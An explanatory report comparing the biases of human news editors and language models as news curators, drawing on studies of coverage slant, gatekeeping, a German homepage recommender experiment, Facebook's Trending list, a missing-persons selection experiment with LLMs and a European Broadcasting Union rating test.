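# Human editors and language models as news curators: how their biases compare

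## How a news digest is made and where bias can enter

A news digest is a short selection of condensed news items, such as a morning email or the summary column on a newspaper's front page. Producing one requires curation, which means deciding which stories and outlets reach the reader, in what order and in what words. Human editors did all of this work for most of the history of the press, but language models have taken over a growing share since about 2023. A language model is a computer system trained on large amounts of text to produce and judge text. The best-known products built on language models are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Both editors and models have biases, which can enter at several points between an event and the summary a reader sees.

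### A story on a human news desk

In an invented example, the city council of Norbridge votes on a Tuesday evening to raise the bus fare. An editor at a regional news site is preparing Wednesday's digest, which has room for eight items.

The story first has to reach the desk, either from a reporter who covers the council or from a wire service, an agency that sells stories to many outlets at once. Later steps can't add a story that nobody covered at this gathering step. The site's managers mostly decided where to look long ago, when they assigned a reporter to the council and nobody to the county jail.

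By six in the morning the editor has perhaps sixty candidates for the eight places. The editor selects stories for their newsworthiness, the judgement that a story deserves coverage or prominence. The fare affects thousands of people and the vote was close, but a warehouse fire has better pictures. If both are selected, the editor then decides their order. Putting the fire first and the fare story fourth means that anyone who stops after three items will miss the fare story.

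The reporter's story runs to five sentences and the digest has room for two, so the editor condenses it, deciding which facts are essential and whose words to keep. The editor writes: "Norbridge bus fares will rise by 50p in March, the first increase since 2016. The mayor says the money will keep night buses running." Then the item needs a headline, which defines in a few words what the story is about. "Bus fares to rise 25%" and "Fare rise saves night buses" would both be defensible, but they would give readers rather different impressions. Last, a colleague checks the item against the reporter's copy and decides whether to pass it, correct it or send it back. This is editorial oversight, which means review by a person who can change or reject the item and who answers for it afterwards.

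### How a language model works

Developers train a language model on a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. During training, the model receives a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each next "token", a word or a piece of one). The training program compares this prediction with the actual next word and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that word more probable. Over trillions of words, these numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, come to capture grammar, many facts, and style. They also reflect the proportions of different material in the collection. If one country's newspapers supply most of the text about a war, the model becomes most likely to describe the war the way those newspapers usually do.

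At this stage the model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers adjust it with human feedback. People compare pairs of answers to the same request and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict their marks, and further training shifts the first model towards answers that the second would score highly. Developers also write guidelines for the raters and now use other models for much of the marking. The raters' tastes and the developer's guidelines both affect what the finished model presents as fair, relevant or too contentious to state without qualification.

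The operator, the company that builds a product on the model, adds standing instructions that the model receives before every user question. Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) wrote a simple set for *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, which tested three models in May 2025. They told each model to act as a news reader's personal assistant and list the titles and links of the ten latest articles, in English only and without commentary. The limit of ten, the preference for the latest articles over the most important and the exclusion of other languages are all editorial policies, even though they read like a technical specification. Readers of commercial products seldom see such instructions.

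Training also stops at some date, so a model on its own has no information about last night's council vote. Developers work around this by connecting the model to a search engine. The model writes a search query, and ordinary software runs it and adds the text of the resulting pages to the model's input, along with the user's question. The model then writes its answer word by word, using those pages and the patterns it learned in training. Most products choose among the more likely next words partly at random, so the same question can produce two different answers.

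### The same story through a model

On Wednesday morning a Norbridge resident asks a chatbot for the local news. The model turns the request into a query, so the first decision is what to search for. "Norbridge news today" and "Norbridge council row" would return different pages. A reader who asks why the council is punishing bus passengers has also done part of the selecting, and some of the framing, before the search begins. An editor who makes one digest for everyone doesn't face this pressure from individual readers.

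In the retrieval step, the system searches for pages and picks those it will use. The pages it can find depend on which sites the search index covers, which publishers block AI companies' crawlers, and which have signed contracts with those companies. If the regional site blocks the chatbot's crawler, the best available page on the fare may be the council's own press release. The system then ranks the pages it finds and keeps the top few. For a general news request, this determines both which events the digest covers and whose account of each event it uses.

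The last step is generation, in which the model writes the answer. It condenses the stories, orders them and writes the headlines in a single pass, whereas a news desk treats these as separate tasks. With a typical chatbot, no one reads the answer before it appears, so it is left to the reader to check it by opening the links.

Minici and colleagues describe this sequence as largely opaque. An outsider sees the question and the answer but little in between, so most of what researchers know about models as curators comes from audits, tests that feed a system controlled inputs and measure its outputs. An audit can show that a model's answers are slanted, but it is much harder to find out whether the slant arose in the query, the ranking or the wording. Researchers studying a newsroom can watch editors work and ask them about their decisions.

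### Where people meet model-curated news

Only a minority of people ask chatbots for news. The Reuters Institute (2026), a research centre at the University of Oxford, bases its yearly Digital News Report on a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. One chapter, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026), reports that 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% call a chatbot their main source. According to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026), 54% of respondents used social media and video networks for news, 52% used television and 51% used news organisations' own sites and apps.

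In the youngest age group, 17% of people use chatbots for news, compared with 5% in the oldest. The heaviest news consumers use them more than twice as much as people who look at the news once a day. The Reuters Institute found that, across 45 markets, 42% of people who get news from chatbots ask follow-up questions, 35% ask for the latest news, 34% for summaries and 33% for a judgement on whether a source is reliable. Judging reliability goes beyond a digest editor's usual job, because the model is assessing outlets as well as drawing on them.

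Far more people come across model-written summaries than deliberately use AI for news. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) covered nine countries, including Argentina, Japan and the United States. In the week before the survey, 57% of respondents had seen or engaged with AI-generated answers in a search engine, and 20% had seen a bullet-point AI summary of a news item, according to co-author Simon's *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026). Deliberate use of AI for news was 9% in the six countries with earlier data, three times the 2024 figure. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 59% of US adults in an August Pew Research Center survey said they see AI summaries in search results often or extremely often, compared with 45% in 2025.

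These search figures overstate exposure to model-written *news* because people also search for things like recipes and opening hours. Google also turns off its AI Overviews for some news queries, especially those about breaking stories, and shows links to original reporting instead, though the Reuters Institute found Overviews available for background questions on the same events. All of the survey figures also depend on what people notice and remember. Still, Minici and colleagues estimate that between 1.3% and 5% of chatbot queries concern news. At the 2.5 billion messages a day they cite for ChatGPT in 2025, that would come to about 33 million to 125 million news-related messages a day on ChatGPT alone.

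Many of these readers read only the summary. In a Reuters Institute survey across 27 markets, 9% of all respondents used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often click through to the original source, so fewer than half of the users do this regularly.

Language models now also summarise news on devices and on publishers' own pages. Browsers with a built-in assistant can condense whatever article is open, and researchers have audited these summaries for political slant. Apple withdrew news summaries from its phones' notifications for more than a year after the feature produced false headlines, according to MacRumors' *Apple in Talks to Pay Publishers for News Content* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Apple announced contracts with publishers including the Associated Press, the BBC, the Guardian, Newsmax and the Washington Post. Their reporting will feed the answers of its new assistant,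 Siri AI, which will link to the sources. The assistant is still in beta, and Apple does not offer it on iPhones in the European Union. Such contracts help determine whose reporting the model can retrieve. Publishers have a reason to sign because AI answers in search have reduced their traffic, though many are also taking legal action over the use of their work in training, according to Reuters' *Apple Taps News Publishers to Power Responses From Siri AI* (2026).

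The New York Times has tried a narrower design. In August 2026 it was showing a small subset of visitors a search page that answers queries with excerpts, links and AI-generated summaries of the paper's own articles. Tani (2026), in *New York Times tests out AI-generated search summaries*, calls it the news department's first test of AI text that reaches readers without going through a Times journalist or editor. Editors have already chosen, written and checked every underlying story, so the model cannot introduce bias through its choice of outlet. It can still do so when it ranks and condenses articles. The condensing worries the paper's union, which wants a contract clause requiring human oversight of AI. According to Tani, such a clause would make the tool impractical.

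### Bias, noise, slant and framing

In this report, bias is an error or preference that leans the same way across many decisions, relative to a stated yardstick. Noise is scatter between judgements of the same item that leans in no particular direction. If the Norbridge editor gives the mayor the last word in nine council stories out of ten, that is a bias when the yardstick is an even split. If the same editor would have run the fare story on Wednesday but dropped it on Thursday, when tired, that is noise. A model can show both. Its answers will vary if it is asked the same question twenty times, perhaps around a midpoint that is itself biased. Noise tends to cancel out over many decisions, but bias does not. A single lopsided summary is weak evidence of bias because it could be noise.

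Slant is a lean towards one political side, in content or wording. Framing is broader and means selecting, stressing or wording facts so that one interpretation stands out. "Low-paid workers face dearer buses" and "Council protects night services" are two frames for the same vote, and neither is false. They are also slanted, because they favour opposing sides. A frame can be politically neutral, as when a digest presents every council vote as a personal quarrel.

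### Three yardsticks

Researchers have compared summaries with three different things: the source article, a summary written by a person, and an outside standard, such as equal space for each side or the ratings of a panel of readers. The results can contradict one another even when every measurement is correct. Here is the Norbridge reporter's story in full:

> Norbridge council voted 7–5 on Tuesday to raise the bus fare from £2.00 to £2.50 in March, the first increase since 2016. Riders' groups called it a tax on the poor. Nurses and cleaners queued to speak against it. "Some of us will be choosing between the bus and lunch," a hospital cleaner said. Mayor Ana Reyes said the city would otherwise have to cut its night buses.

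And here are two summaries that a model might produce.

> **A.** Norbridge will raise its bus fare by 50p in March. Riders' groups called it a tax on the poor, nurses and cleaners spoke against it, and one cleaner said some would have to choose between the bus and lunch. The mayor said the alternative was cutting night buses.

> **B.** Norbridge will raise its bus fare by 50p in March. Riders' groups called it a tax on the poor. The mayor said the alternative was cutting night buses.

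A rough but usable measure is to count the points made for and against the increase. The article and summary A each have three against and one for. Summary B has one of each. The editor's digest item, which quoted only the mayor, has none against and one for.

| | Compared with the article (3 against, 1 for) | Compared with the editor's item (0 against, 1 for) | Compared with equal space (1 against, 1 for) |
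|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | Neutral | Leans towards the riders | Leans towards the riders |
| Summary B | Leans towards the council | Leans towards the riders | Neutral |

Summary B therefore leans towards the council, towards the riders or neither way, depending on the comparison. Readers need to know which of these comparisons a study used before they can interpret its finding that a model "shifts news to the right" or "is balanced".

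Each yardstick has a weakness. Comparing the summary with the article isolates what the model changed, but a faithful summary of a slanted story would pass. It also can't show whether the Norbridge reporter favoured the riders or simply described a meeting at which nearly everyone objected. Comparing it with a human summary shows how a reader's digest would change if a model replaced the editor, but treats every habit of the editor as correct. An outside standard avoids both problems, but the choice of standard is open to dispute. Equal space for each side, for example, suits a dispute over bus fares but would be a poor rule for a story in which one side has its facts wrong.

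Measuring bias in the choice of outlets also requires a baseline, and there is no source article to serve as one. Minici and colleagues compared the outlets that their three models returned with those on Google News. They scored the outlets using Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that places news sites on a seven-step scale from far left to extreme right and grades their factual reliability. They also checked reliability against the list of sources that Wikipedia's editors maintain by consensus, so that the result would not depend on one organisation's judgement. The use of Google News as a baseline can be disputed too. An earlier audit by Hernandes and Corsi, which they cite, found that Google itself favours a small set of news outlets and leans left, so a model that matched it exactly would be counted as neutral despite having the same lean.

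## The biases of human editors and the case for using a model

To compare a model with human editors, we need to know the editors' own biases. Researchers have studied these mostly by counting what newspapers and broadcasters publish. They have found that editors favour rare and dramatic events, bad news and official accounts, and that a newspaper's political slant tends to follow its readers' politics.

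### Dramatic events and bad news

Gatekeeping is the traditional name for an editor's power to decide which events make the news. Editors seldom write down their criteria, but they regularly favor events that are new, dramatic and about identifiable people. These preferences are known as news values.

Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) measures the preference for drama. For 15 causes of death in the United States in 2023, it compares each cause's share of deaths with the share of articles that mentioned it in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Fox News website. Heart disease and cancer made up 56% of these deaths but 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism received more than half of the coverage. In the New York Times, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths. For terrorism, which killed 16 people in the country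 that year, the ratio was over 18,000. The three outlets have different politics but nearly the same distribution of coverage, so this bias seems to come from the profession rather than from partisanship.

The share of deaths from each cause is an independent but debatable standard for judging news coverage. Our World in Data does not want newspapers to match it, since a paper full of stories about kidney failure would soon go out of business. A murder also leads to an investigation and a trial that the public has reason to follow. The mismatch between coverage and deaths still matters if readers treat the news as a representative sample of the world. In 23 of 27 Gallup surveys since 1993, most Americans thought crime had risen since the year before, although crime rates fell a great deal over the period.

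Editors also prefer bad news. Sacerdote, Sehgal and Cook (2020), in *Why Is All COVID-19 News Bad News?*, measured the tone of roughly 20,000 English-language articles from the first seven months of 2020. They used 200 articles that human readers had classified as strongly positive or negative to train a statistical program. The program identified the phrases that best predicted those classifications ("death toll" for negative articles, "clinical trial" for positive ones) and then scored the rest. By this measure, 91% of articles from leading US outlets were negative, compared with 54% from leading outlets elsewhere and 65% from scientific journals. Adjusting for article length and publication week reduced the gap between US and foreign outlets to 25 percentage points. Between late April and late June, while US cases were falling, the leading US outlets ran 5.3 stories mentioning increases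 for every one mentioning decreases.

Fox News was about as negative as CNN. The New York Times' most-read COVID articles were even more negative, which is one reason Sacerdote and colleagues attribute the pattern to reader demand. Sacerdote told WBUR (2021) that the team had come across no false reporting, only an emphasis on the negative. It is hard to say how much of that emphasis was excessive, because the pandemic differed from country to country. The St. Louis Fed's *Perspectives on U.S. Media Coverage of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) calls it unclear whether US outlets over-reported bad news. Before 2020 the same outlets were only modestly more negative than the others, so the 91% figure shouldn't be applied to ordinary news.

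### Official accounts

Reporters get much of what they know about an event from other people. *Identifying Informational Sources in News Articles* (2023) used software to trace the sources in about 9,000 articles and found that roughly half the sentences relied on a source. The most-used source in an article usually supplied about 35% of those sentences. In an earlier count, *Don't quote me on that* (2021), government representatives and decision-makers were among the most common types of source, while victims and witnesses were among the rarest. There are practical reasons for this. For example, a reporter can reach a police press office at six in the morning more easily than a bereaved family.

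Reliance on officials can also affect the wording of news. In 2021 the Los Angeles Police Department announced that officers had found a 14-year-old "who was struck by gunfire". An officer had shot the girl through a wall. Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues (2025), in *Officer-Involved*, searched the captions of US television news from 2013 to 2019 for four constructions that obscure who did what, such as "a man was killed" or "officer-involved shooting". They compared coverage of about 6,000 police killings with coverage of 8,000 civilian gun homicides. They kept only homicides for which the story identified a suspect, because broadcasters often have a good reason not to mention the killer when no suspect is known. At least one of the constructions appeared in 35.6% of stories about police killings and 28.8% of stories about the other homicides. The relative difference was larger in opening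 sentences, at 40%.

In an online experiment with 2,402 participants, people who read such vague wording held the officer less responsible and were less inclined to demand penalties, especially when the story mentioned no weapon. Local voting patterns made little difference to how often stations used it, and a station's owner or political slant made none. When statements from six police departments about shootings were vaguer, coverage of the same incidents tended to be vaguer too. This correlation suggests that journalists were repeating the police's language more than expressing their own politics, though some incidents may be harder to describe plainly.

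### Political slant: readers and owners

*What Drives Media Slant?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010) scores newspapers' slant by comparing their wording with that of politicians in Congress, so nobody has to judge individual articles. Politicians choose words for effect, so a newspaper that shares one party's vocabulary probably leans that party's way. In Congress in 2005, Republicans called the tax on inherited wealth the "death tax" 365 times and the "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. The Washington Post, which readers regard as the more liberal paper, printed "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax". In the conservative Washington Times, the ratio was 1.3.

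The full method does this with 1,000 phrases. The authors set aside phrases that newspapers hardly ever print, then took the 500 two-word and 500 three-word phrases that best separated the parties in the 2005 Congressional Record. For each phrase *p* they fitted a straight line between its share of a member's speech and the member's politics. Their measure of politics was George W. Bush's 2004 share of the vote in the member's district or state. The line has an intercept aₚ and a slope bₚ, and the slope is positive if members from more Republican places use the phrase more. Next they counted the phrases in the news pages of 433 daily newspapers. If phrase *p* makes up a share fₚₙ of all the uses in newspaper *n*, the paper's slant is

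> ŷₙ = Σ bₚ(fₚₙ − aₚ) / Σ bₚ²

where both sums run over all the phrases. A newspaper's score rises when it makes more use of phrases with a positive slope, and the most partisan phrases count the most. The result is an estimate of how Republican the newspaper's district would be if the newspaper were a member of Congress.

This index can rank newspapers against one another, but no score on it represents unbiased reporting. The index is also noisy. When it is applied back to members of Congress, the scores have a correlation of 0.61 with the members' actual politics, which implies that about 63% of the variation is noise. A single phrase can also distort a newspaper's score. The study excludes the Chicago Defender because its frequent use of "African American", a phrase typical of liberal members of Congress, gave it a score far outside the range of the others.

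Readers' politics explained about 20% of the variation in measured slant, while owners explained about 4%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If newspapers' scores are as noisy as those of members of Congress, only about 37% of the variation is real, and readers' politics account for more than half of that. Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated, imprecisely, that a typical paper would lose about 18% of its variable profit by moving one standard deviation away from the most profitable slant. To test whether local journalists' own opinions could explain the pattern, they scored only the stories from newspapers' Washington bureaus. Those stories still followed the politics of each paper's readers, even though the journalists who wrote them live far from those readers.

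An average over a year's coverage can hide an owner's influence on particular subjects. Gentzkow and Shapiro mention, for example, that newspapers whose parent companies stood to gain from the 1996 Telecommunications Act covered it more favourably. Mastrorocco and Ornaghi analysed 8.5 million news stories and found that local television stations reported less local crime after Sinclair, a large US broadcasting group, bought them. The newspaper figures also date from 2005, when local papers had far more readers than they do now.

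### An algorithm on a German homepage

If reader demand explains much of this, software that gives readers what they click on may not correct it. Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2021), in *The Editor and the Algorithm*, tested such software at a large German news site from December 2017 to May 2018. The site is free to read and funded by advertising. Its editors kept about 80 articles on the homepage at a time and chose their order. On each visit, the experiment randomly showed either the editors' page or a version in which an algorithm chose the fourth article.

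The algorithm was a recommender, not a language model. It used the visitor's past clicks and the day's general traffic to predict which category of news the visitor would most likely open. It then moved an article from that category up to fourth place, typically from ten places further down.

Averaged over all sessions, clicks on the fourth slot were 1.1% lower with the algorithm than with the editors. Among sessions by the same person, however, clicks were about 4% higher with the algorithm. The results probably differ because the second comparison excludes people who came only once, about whom the algorithm knew nothing. The editors did better with visitors who had come three times or fewer, but the algorithm overtook them after about five visits. Its advantage reached 18.5% by 50 visits, and more data added little after that.

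Editors also did better on days with surprising news, such as sudden turns in the coalition talks of early 2018 or German gold medals at the Winter Olympics. For six days in January, a programming error stopped the algorithm from receiving new data about individual readers, and clicks in its slot fell 11% below the editors' level. According to *Algorithmic recommendation technology or human curation?* (2023), a summary from Carnegie Mellon University, experienced editors did better than inexperienced ones. In *The Editor and the Algorithm* (2024), the final version of the study, Peukert, Sen and Claussen calculate that the best combination of editor and algorithm could raise clicks by up to 13%.

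The algorithm also narrowed what people read. Claussen and colleagues measured this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use for market concentration. It squares the percentage of a reader's clicks that go to each category and adds up the results. Someone who reads only sport scores 10,000, and someone who divides their clicks equally among four categories scores 2,500. The average was already about 7,500, and for the fourth slot it was 6% higher under the algorithm. The narrowing increased with the number of visits and was greatest among readers whose habits had been narrow before the experiment.

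Clicks are a poor measure of a news digest, but the editors were also choosing partly for clicks, since the categories they favoured on the homepage were those that drew the most. The experiment therefore compared two ways of pleasing readers, and the algorithm had detailed information about each reader. It covered a slot that received about 3% of the site's clicks, and the algorithm could choose only from articles that editors had already approved.

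### Facebook's Trending list

In 2016 Facebook gave software much more control over its Trending feature, which listed the topics users were discussing most, with short descriptions by a team of editors. That May, a news report alleged that the feature suppressed conservative news, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Facebook changes 'Trending' feature to rely less on human editors*. Facebook investigated and found no systematic bias, but in August it automated most of the work. In *Search FYI*, its announcement of the change, Facebook argued that software could cover more topics in more countries, and that staff would now "make fewer individual decisions about topics". A few people remained to confirm that each topic concerned a real event. The company laid off 19 curators and seven copy editors, according to an Atlantic report reproduced in Pixel Envy's *Facebook Trending Stories Are Now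 Guided Programmatically, Obviously*.

Within three days the list was promoting a false story that Fox News had fired the presenter Megyn Kelly for supporting Hillary Clinton. The Washington Times (2016) pointed out that the article misspelled Kelly's name in its second sentence. Facebook apologised and said the story had met the criteria for a trending topic, but that someone should have flagged it as fake. *Facebook Still Has a Fake News Problem* (Ingram, 2016) also reports that the Washington Post followed the list from 31 August to 22 September and found five fake stories and three badly inaccurate ones.

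These figures cannot show how much worse the list became, because there is no matching count from the editors' time. The software was also cruder than a language model, since it detected sharp rises in mentions and did not assess what an article claimed. Fortune (2016) pointed out that any person or program that picks the newsworthy items also excludes the rest, so replacing the editors could not settle the complaint about bias.

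### Four arguments for a model

A reporter may need the police press office to return a call tomorrow, and an editor may know which advertiser a story will annoy. A language model has no career or advertiser to protect, so it has no such reason to soften an item. But the company that runs the model has a product to sell, and it may have contracts with some publishers and face lawsuits from others. It also trains the model towards answers that human raters like. This is a form of audience demand, which mattered far more than ownership in the newspapers Gentzkow and Shapiro studied.

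An operator can also give a model one written rule, such as "If the story identifies who fired the shot, name that person in the first sentence," and apply it to every item at any hour. Newsrooms have style guides too, but people on a deadline follow them unevenly, and editors often disagree about which stories to include. However, applying a bad rule consistently replaces scattered errors with a systematic bias. The Kelly hoax reached Facebook's list because it met the criteria. Most editorial rules also require more judgment than the one about the shooter. To follow the rule "Choose the most important stories," the model has to rely on its training to determine what is important, and that training probably included a lot of the same crime-heavy coverage.

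The third argument is that a model can read more than an editor can. The editor in the Norbridge example has no time to read the transport committee's minutes. A model can quickly read those, along with statements from riders' groups and coverage in other languages, so it need not depend on whoever sent a press release first. But many pages may repeat a single account. If a police department describes a killing vaguely and forty stations repeat the description, a model that reads all forty will find what looks like independent agreement, and other models reading the same pages may make the same mistake. Reading more also won't turn up news from Norbridge's county jail, because no reporter covers it.

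A model's most useful advantage may be that a tester can run it again with one detail changed. For example, a tester could give it a report of a fatal shooting by a neighbour, then the same report with "police officer" in place of "neighbour", run each version fifty times, and count how often the summaries leave out the person who fired. Moreno-Medina and colleagues needed some 200,000 news stories for a similar comparison of human journalists, and even then the police killings differed from the other homicides in more than the killer's job. A tester could also change the race of a missing person, since newsrooms have long faced criticism for giving white victims more coverage.

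Testing can detect a model's bias, however, but the operator still has to correct it. Someone also has to pay for the test. The operator can replace the model a month later, leaving outsiders with findings about a model that is no longer in use. A test of the summary alone also misses any bias in the search and ranking that came before it.

### What editors add

Editors can gather information that is not yet in any text, whereas all four arguments cover only the choice among finished texts. If the Norbridge editor doubts the mayor's claim about night buses, they can ring the bus company or send the reporter back to the council. According to *Identifying Informational Sources in News Articles*, articles gain two sources on average with each new version. A model that summarises the first version therefore works from the one with the fewest sources, while the editor may know that a second call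 is due in an hour. The German editors' advantage on surprising days may have a similar explanation, because the algorithm's data did not include their professional experience.

Editors also carry public responsibility. Readers can complain to a named person, who can explain why the fare story came fourth and who may lose a job over a serious mistake. Robinson Meyer, whose Atlantic piece Pixel Envy quotes, thought Facebook's change looked like an attempt to "wriggle out of editorial responsibility". A chatbot's operator is also responsible for its product in general, but usually nobody there decided to include a particular story in a reader's answer.

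Correction depends on a public text. Our World in Data's comparison of deaths and coverage, published on 6 October 2025, counted drug overdoses twice. Someone outside the team noticed. Three days later the organisation corrected the figures, which lowered accidents' share of deaths from 9.5% to 7.8%, and added a note to the article explaining the change. Removing an item is a weaker remedy. Facebook took the Kelly hoax off its Trending list, but Poynter (2016) found that another page posted a nearly identical story on 10 September and drew 13,000 reactions. A chatbot's answer normally appears in one private conversation, so other readers cannot report a mistake in it, and the operator has no shared page on which to publish a correction.

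## Choosing which stories count as news

A newspaper can follow up only a few of the missing-person notices that police issue, and American newsrooms have long given more coverage to young, middle-class white women than to women of colour or men. The journalist Gwen Ifill coined the phrase "missing white woman syndrome" for this pattern. In 2021 the search for Gabby Petito, a white woman, became a national story, while Daniel Robinson, a Black man who had disappeared earlier that year, remained little known. In *Exploring the News Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025), Long, McCray and colleagues tested whether language models would repeat this bias. Most of the models instead preferred cases in which the notice described the missing person as Black.

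### Changing the race of a missing person

The researchers wrote 40 fictional disappearances. For each trial, a program drew 20 of them, added local place names and randomly assigned each missing person a gender and a race, keeping the groups balanced. The researchers told the model to act as an experienced assignment editor, who decides which stories reporters pursue, at a newspaper in Charlotte, Minneapolis or Phoenix. The model had to pick a fixed number of cases, such as two or five, using journalistic judgement and ignoring likely clicks. Because the program assigned race at random, a consistent gap over many trials in how often the model picked Black and white people could not come from the circumstances of their cases.

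The test covered eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek V3, all now well behind the current versions. Seven chose cases labelled Black more often than cases labelled white. GPT-4o chose about two Black cases for every white one, from a list with equal numbers of each. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which chose almost equal numbers. When the lists also included Latino and Asian people, the models usually chose Black cases most often, then Latino, then white and finally Asian.

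Another version of the experiment replaced the racial labels with names that earlier research had found Americans associate with Black, white or Latino people. Most of the gap disappeared. GPT-4o and Mistral Large still had a small but statistically significant preference for Black names, while Llama 3.1, which had strongly favoured Black cases when given labels, very slightly favoured white names. When the researchers supplied both a name and a label, the strong preference came back.

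Long and colleagues suggest several causes. Developers use human feedback to steer models away from prejudiced answers, and this training may overcorrect, so that a model favours minorities whenever a text mentions race. The models may also interpret "journalistic judgement" in light of recent public concern about racial disparities. Or they may associate the racial label with poverty, and so with greater danger to the missing person. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Asking a model why it chose a case wouldn't do so either, since its stated reasons are not reliable evidence of how it made the choice.

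Whether the preference is a fault depends on the standard used. If similar cases deserve similar treatment, a two-to-one preference is a large bias. An editor might defend it as compensation, because newspapers have given Black victims too little attention and favouring them now would bring total coverage closer to equality. The results with names weaken this defence, because an editor with that aim would favour a Black man whether or not the notice stated his race. The models also ranked cases labelled Asian below white ones, which is hard to explain as compensation. The instructions also contained nothing about the newspaper's past coverage, so the models could not base their choices on whether it still had a gap to close.

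The label therefore seems to account for most of the effect. Either the models did not reliably infer race from names, or they inferred it and did not act on it. The researchers had left out names that people associate with the most disadvantaged backgrounds, which may have weakened the signal. Real notices usually state race because it helps people recognise the missing person, so the labelled version is closer to what a newsroom would give a model. An operator could remove the race field before the model ranks the cases and restore it for the reporter. That would have removed most of the gap in this experiment, but it would also stop a newsroom from deliberately correcting racial imbalances in its past coverage.

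Rewording the instructions is a less certain remedy. While developing the experiment, the researchers tried many sets of instructions and got nearly identical choices. In a later poster that includes newer models, Long and colleagues report that instructions do change the level of bias. They randomly told the models to treat cases equally, to promote social justice or to follow journalistic principles, and ran each combination 50 times. Most models still preferred Black cases, though again much less so when only names indicated race. A newsroom that adds "treat everyone equally" to its instructions would have to measure how this affects its own model's choices.

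The experiment shows that the models' bias runs in a different direction from that of human editors, but not which bias is larger. Human editors did not judge the same 40 scenarios, and the evidence of their bias comes from real coverage, where victims differ in much more than race.

The models also differed in which other details made them more likely to choose a disappearance as news. Children made up about 75% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choices and about 25% of those of OpenAI's o3-mini, while GPT-4o almost never chose an elderly person. A newspaper that switched AI suppliers could therefore end up with a rather different set of missing-person stories without any editor deciding on the change. All the models chose women about 60% of the time, but Long and colleagues hesitate to call this a bias because women may face greater danger. Hints that someone had harmed the missing person are common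 in cases that become famous, but they made little difference to any model's choices.

### Editors and models rate the same articles

The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, has compared models with working editors. Its news exchange, A European Perspective, receives about 2,000 stories a day, more than its editors can read. *Public Service Algorithm* (Mel and Noir, 2025) describes a plan in which a model scores every incoming story and editors use the scores as a threshold for what to offer readers. In a test of this plan, editors and models rated the same 30 articles, which were chosen at random and translated into English.

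The editors and models rated stories on four criteria: in-depth analysis, diversity (stories about under-reported communities), relevance across borders, and a forward-looking approach to common problems. A story could earn up to five points on each. For example, the five points for in-depth analysis were for verifiable facts, essential details, an expert voice, at least two named sources and broader insights. The models' guide was longer than the editors' and included, for instance, the rule that an article with only a news agency's byline did not count as original reporting. The eight models, all from 2024, included GPT-4o and versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The project recruited 30 editors, of whom 27 took part, and the panel completed 68.9% of the ratings.

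The editors disagreed widely even though they had a written guide and a briefing. Their scores for a single article typically spanned about two of the five points, and some ratings fell outside that range. One editor's diversity scores averaged 0.18, while another's averaged 3.2. Some of that difference may come from which articles they rated, but the first editor was strict on every criterion and the second was lenient on most.

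Mel and Noir measured the editors' reliability with the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between articles and how much comes from the people rating them. The version they used applies to the average of several editors:

> ICC = A / (A + D / k)

Here A is the variance between articles, D is the variance from disagreement among editors, and k is the number of editors in the average. A result of 1 would mean that the average perfectly separates better articles from worse ones. The panel scored 0.94 for in-depth analysis, 0.89 for cross-border relevance, 0.79 for diversity and 0.75 for forward-looking stories, which are moderate to excellent results by the usual conventions.

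Editors can disagree a great deal and still produce these high figures, because the formula divides D by the number of editors. If the average came from ten editors, an ICC of 0.75 would imply only about 0.23 for one editor working alone, and 0.94 would imply about 0.62. With twenty editors, 0.75 would imply about 0.13 for one editor. The average of many editors' scores can therefore be reliable even when each editor's scores are not, but most news desks do not have twenty people scoring every story.

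To compare the models with the panel, Mel and Noir averaged the editors' scores and took the five highest-rated articles, which were numbers 5, 24, 12, 3 and 1. Precision@5 is the share of these that also appear in a model's top five. Qwen's list was 24, 3, 12, 5 and 29, so it matched four out of five:

> Precision@5 = 4 / 5 = 0.80

Mel and Noir report a score of 0.75 for both Qwen and Mistral NeMo, but their published lists give 0.80 for both, and 0.75 is not a possible score with five places. Choosing five of the 30 articles at random would produce fewer than one match on average.

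Precision@5 doesn't depend on the order of the articles, but their other measure, NDCG@5 (normalised discounted cumulative gain), is higher when highly rated articles are near the top. To calculate it, they divide the editors' average score for each article on the model's list by a number that grows with the article's position: 1 for first place, about 1.6 for second and about 2.6 for fifth. They then add up the results and divide by the total for the best possible order, so a perfect list scores 1. Command R+ and Mistral Large each matched two of the editors' articles. Command R+ put them first and second and scored 0.82, while Mistral Large put them fourth and fifth and scored 0.51.

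| Model | Articles matched in the editors' top five | NDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4 | 0.95 |
| Mistral NeMo | 4 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 | 0.91 |
| Command R+ | 2 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 0.81 |
| WizardLM-2 | 2 | 0.66 |
| Mistral Large | 2 | 0.51 |

Mel and Noir conclude that the best models can approximate a panel's collective judgement. This is useful for an exchange with 2,000 stories a day, but the result is based on 30 articles, and a single article changes Precision@5 by 0.2. The comparison also lacks a human baseline, because nobody calculated how many of the panel's top five an individual editor would have matched. Given the spread of scores, many editors might have done worse than Qwen. Without that baseline, a score of 0.80 doesn't show whether the model is better or worse than the one editor it might replace.

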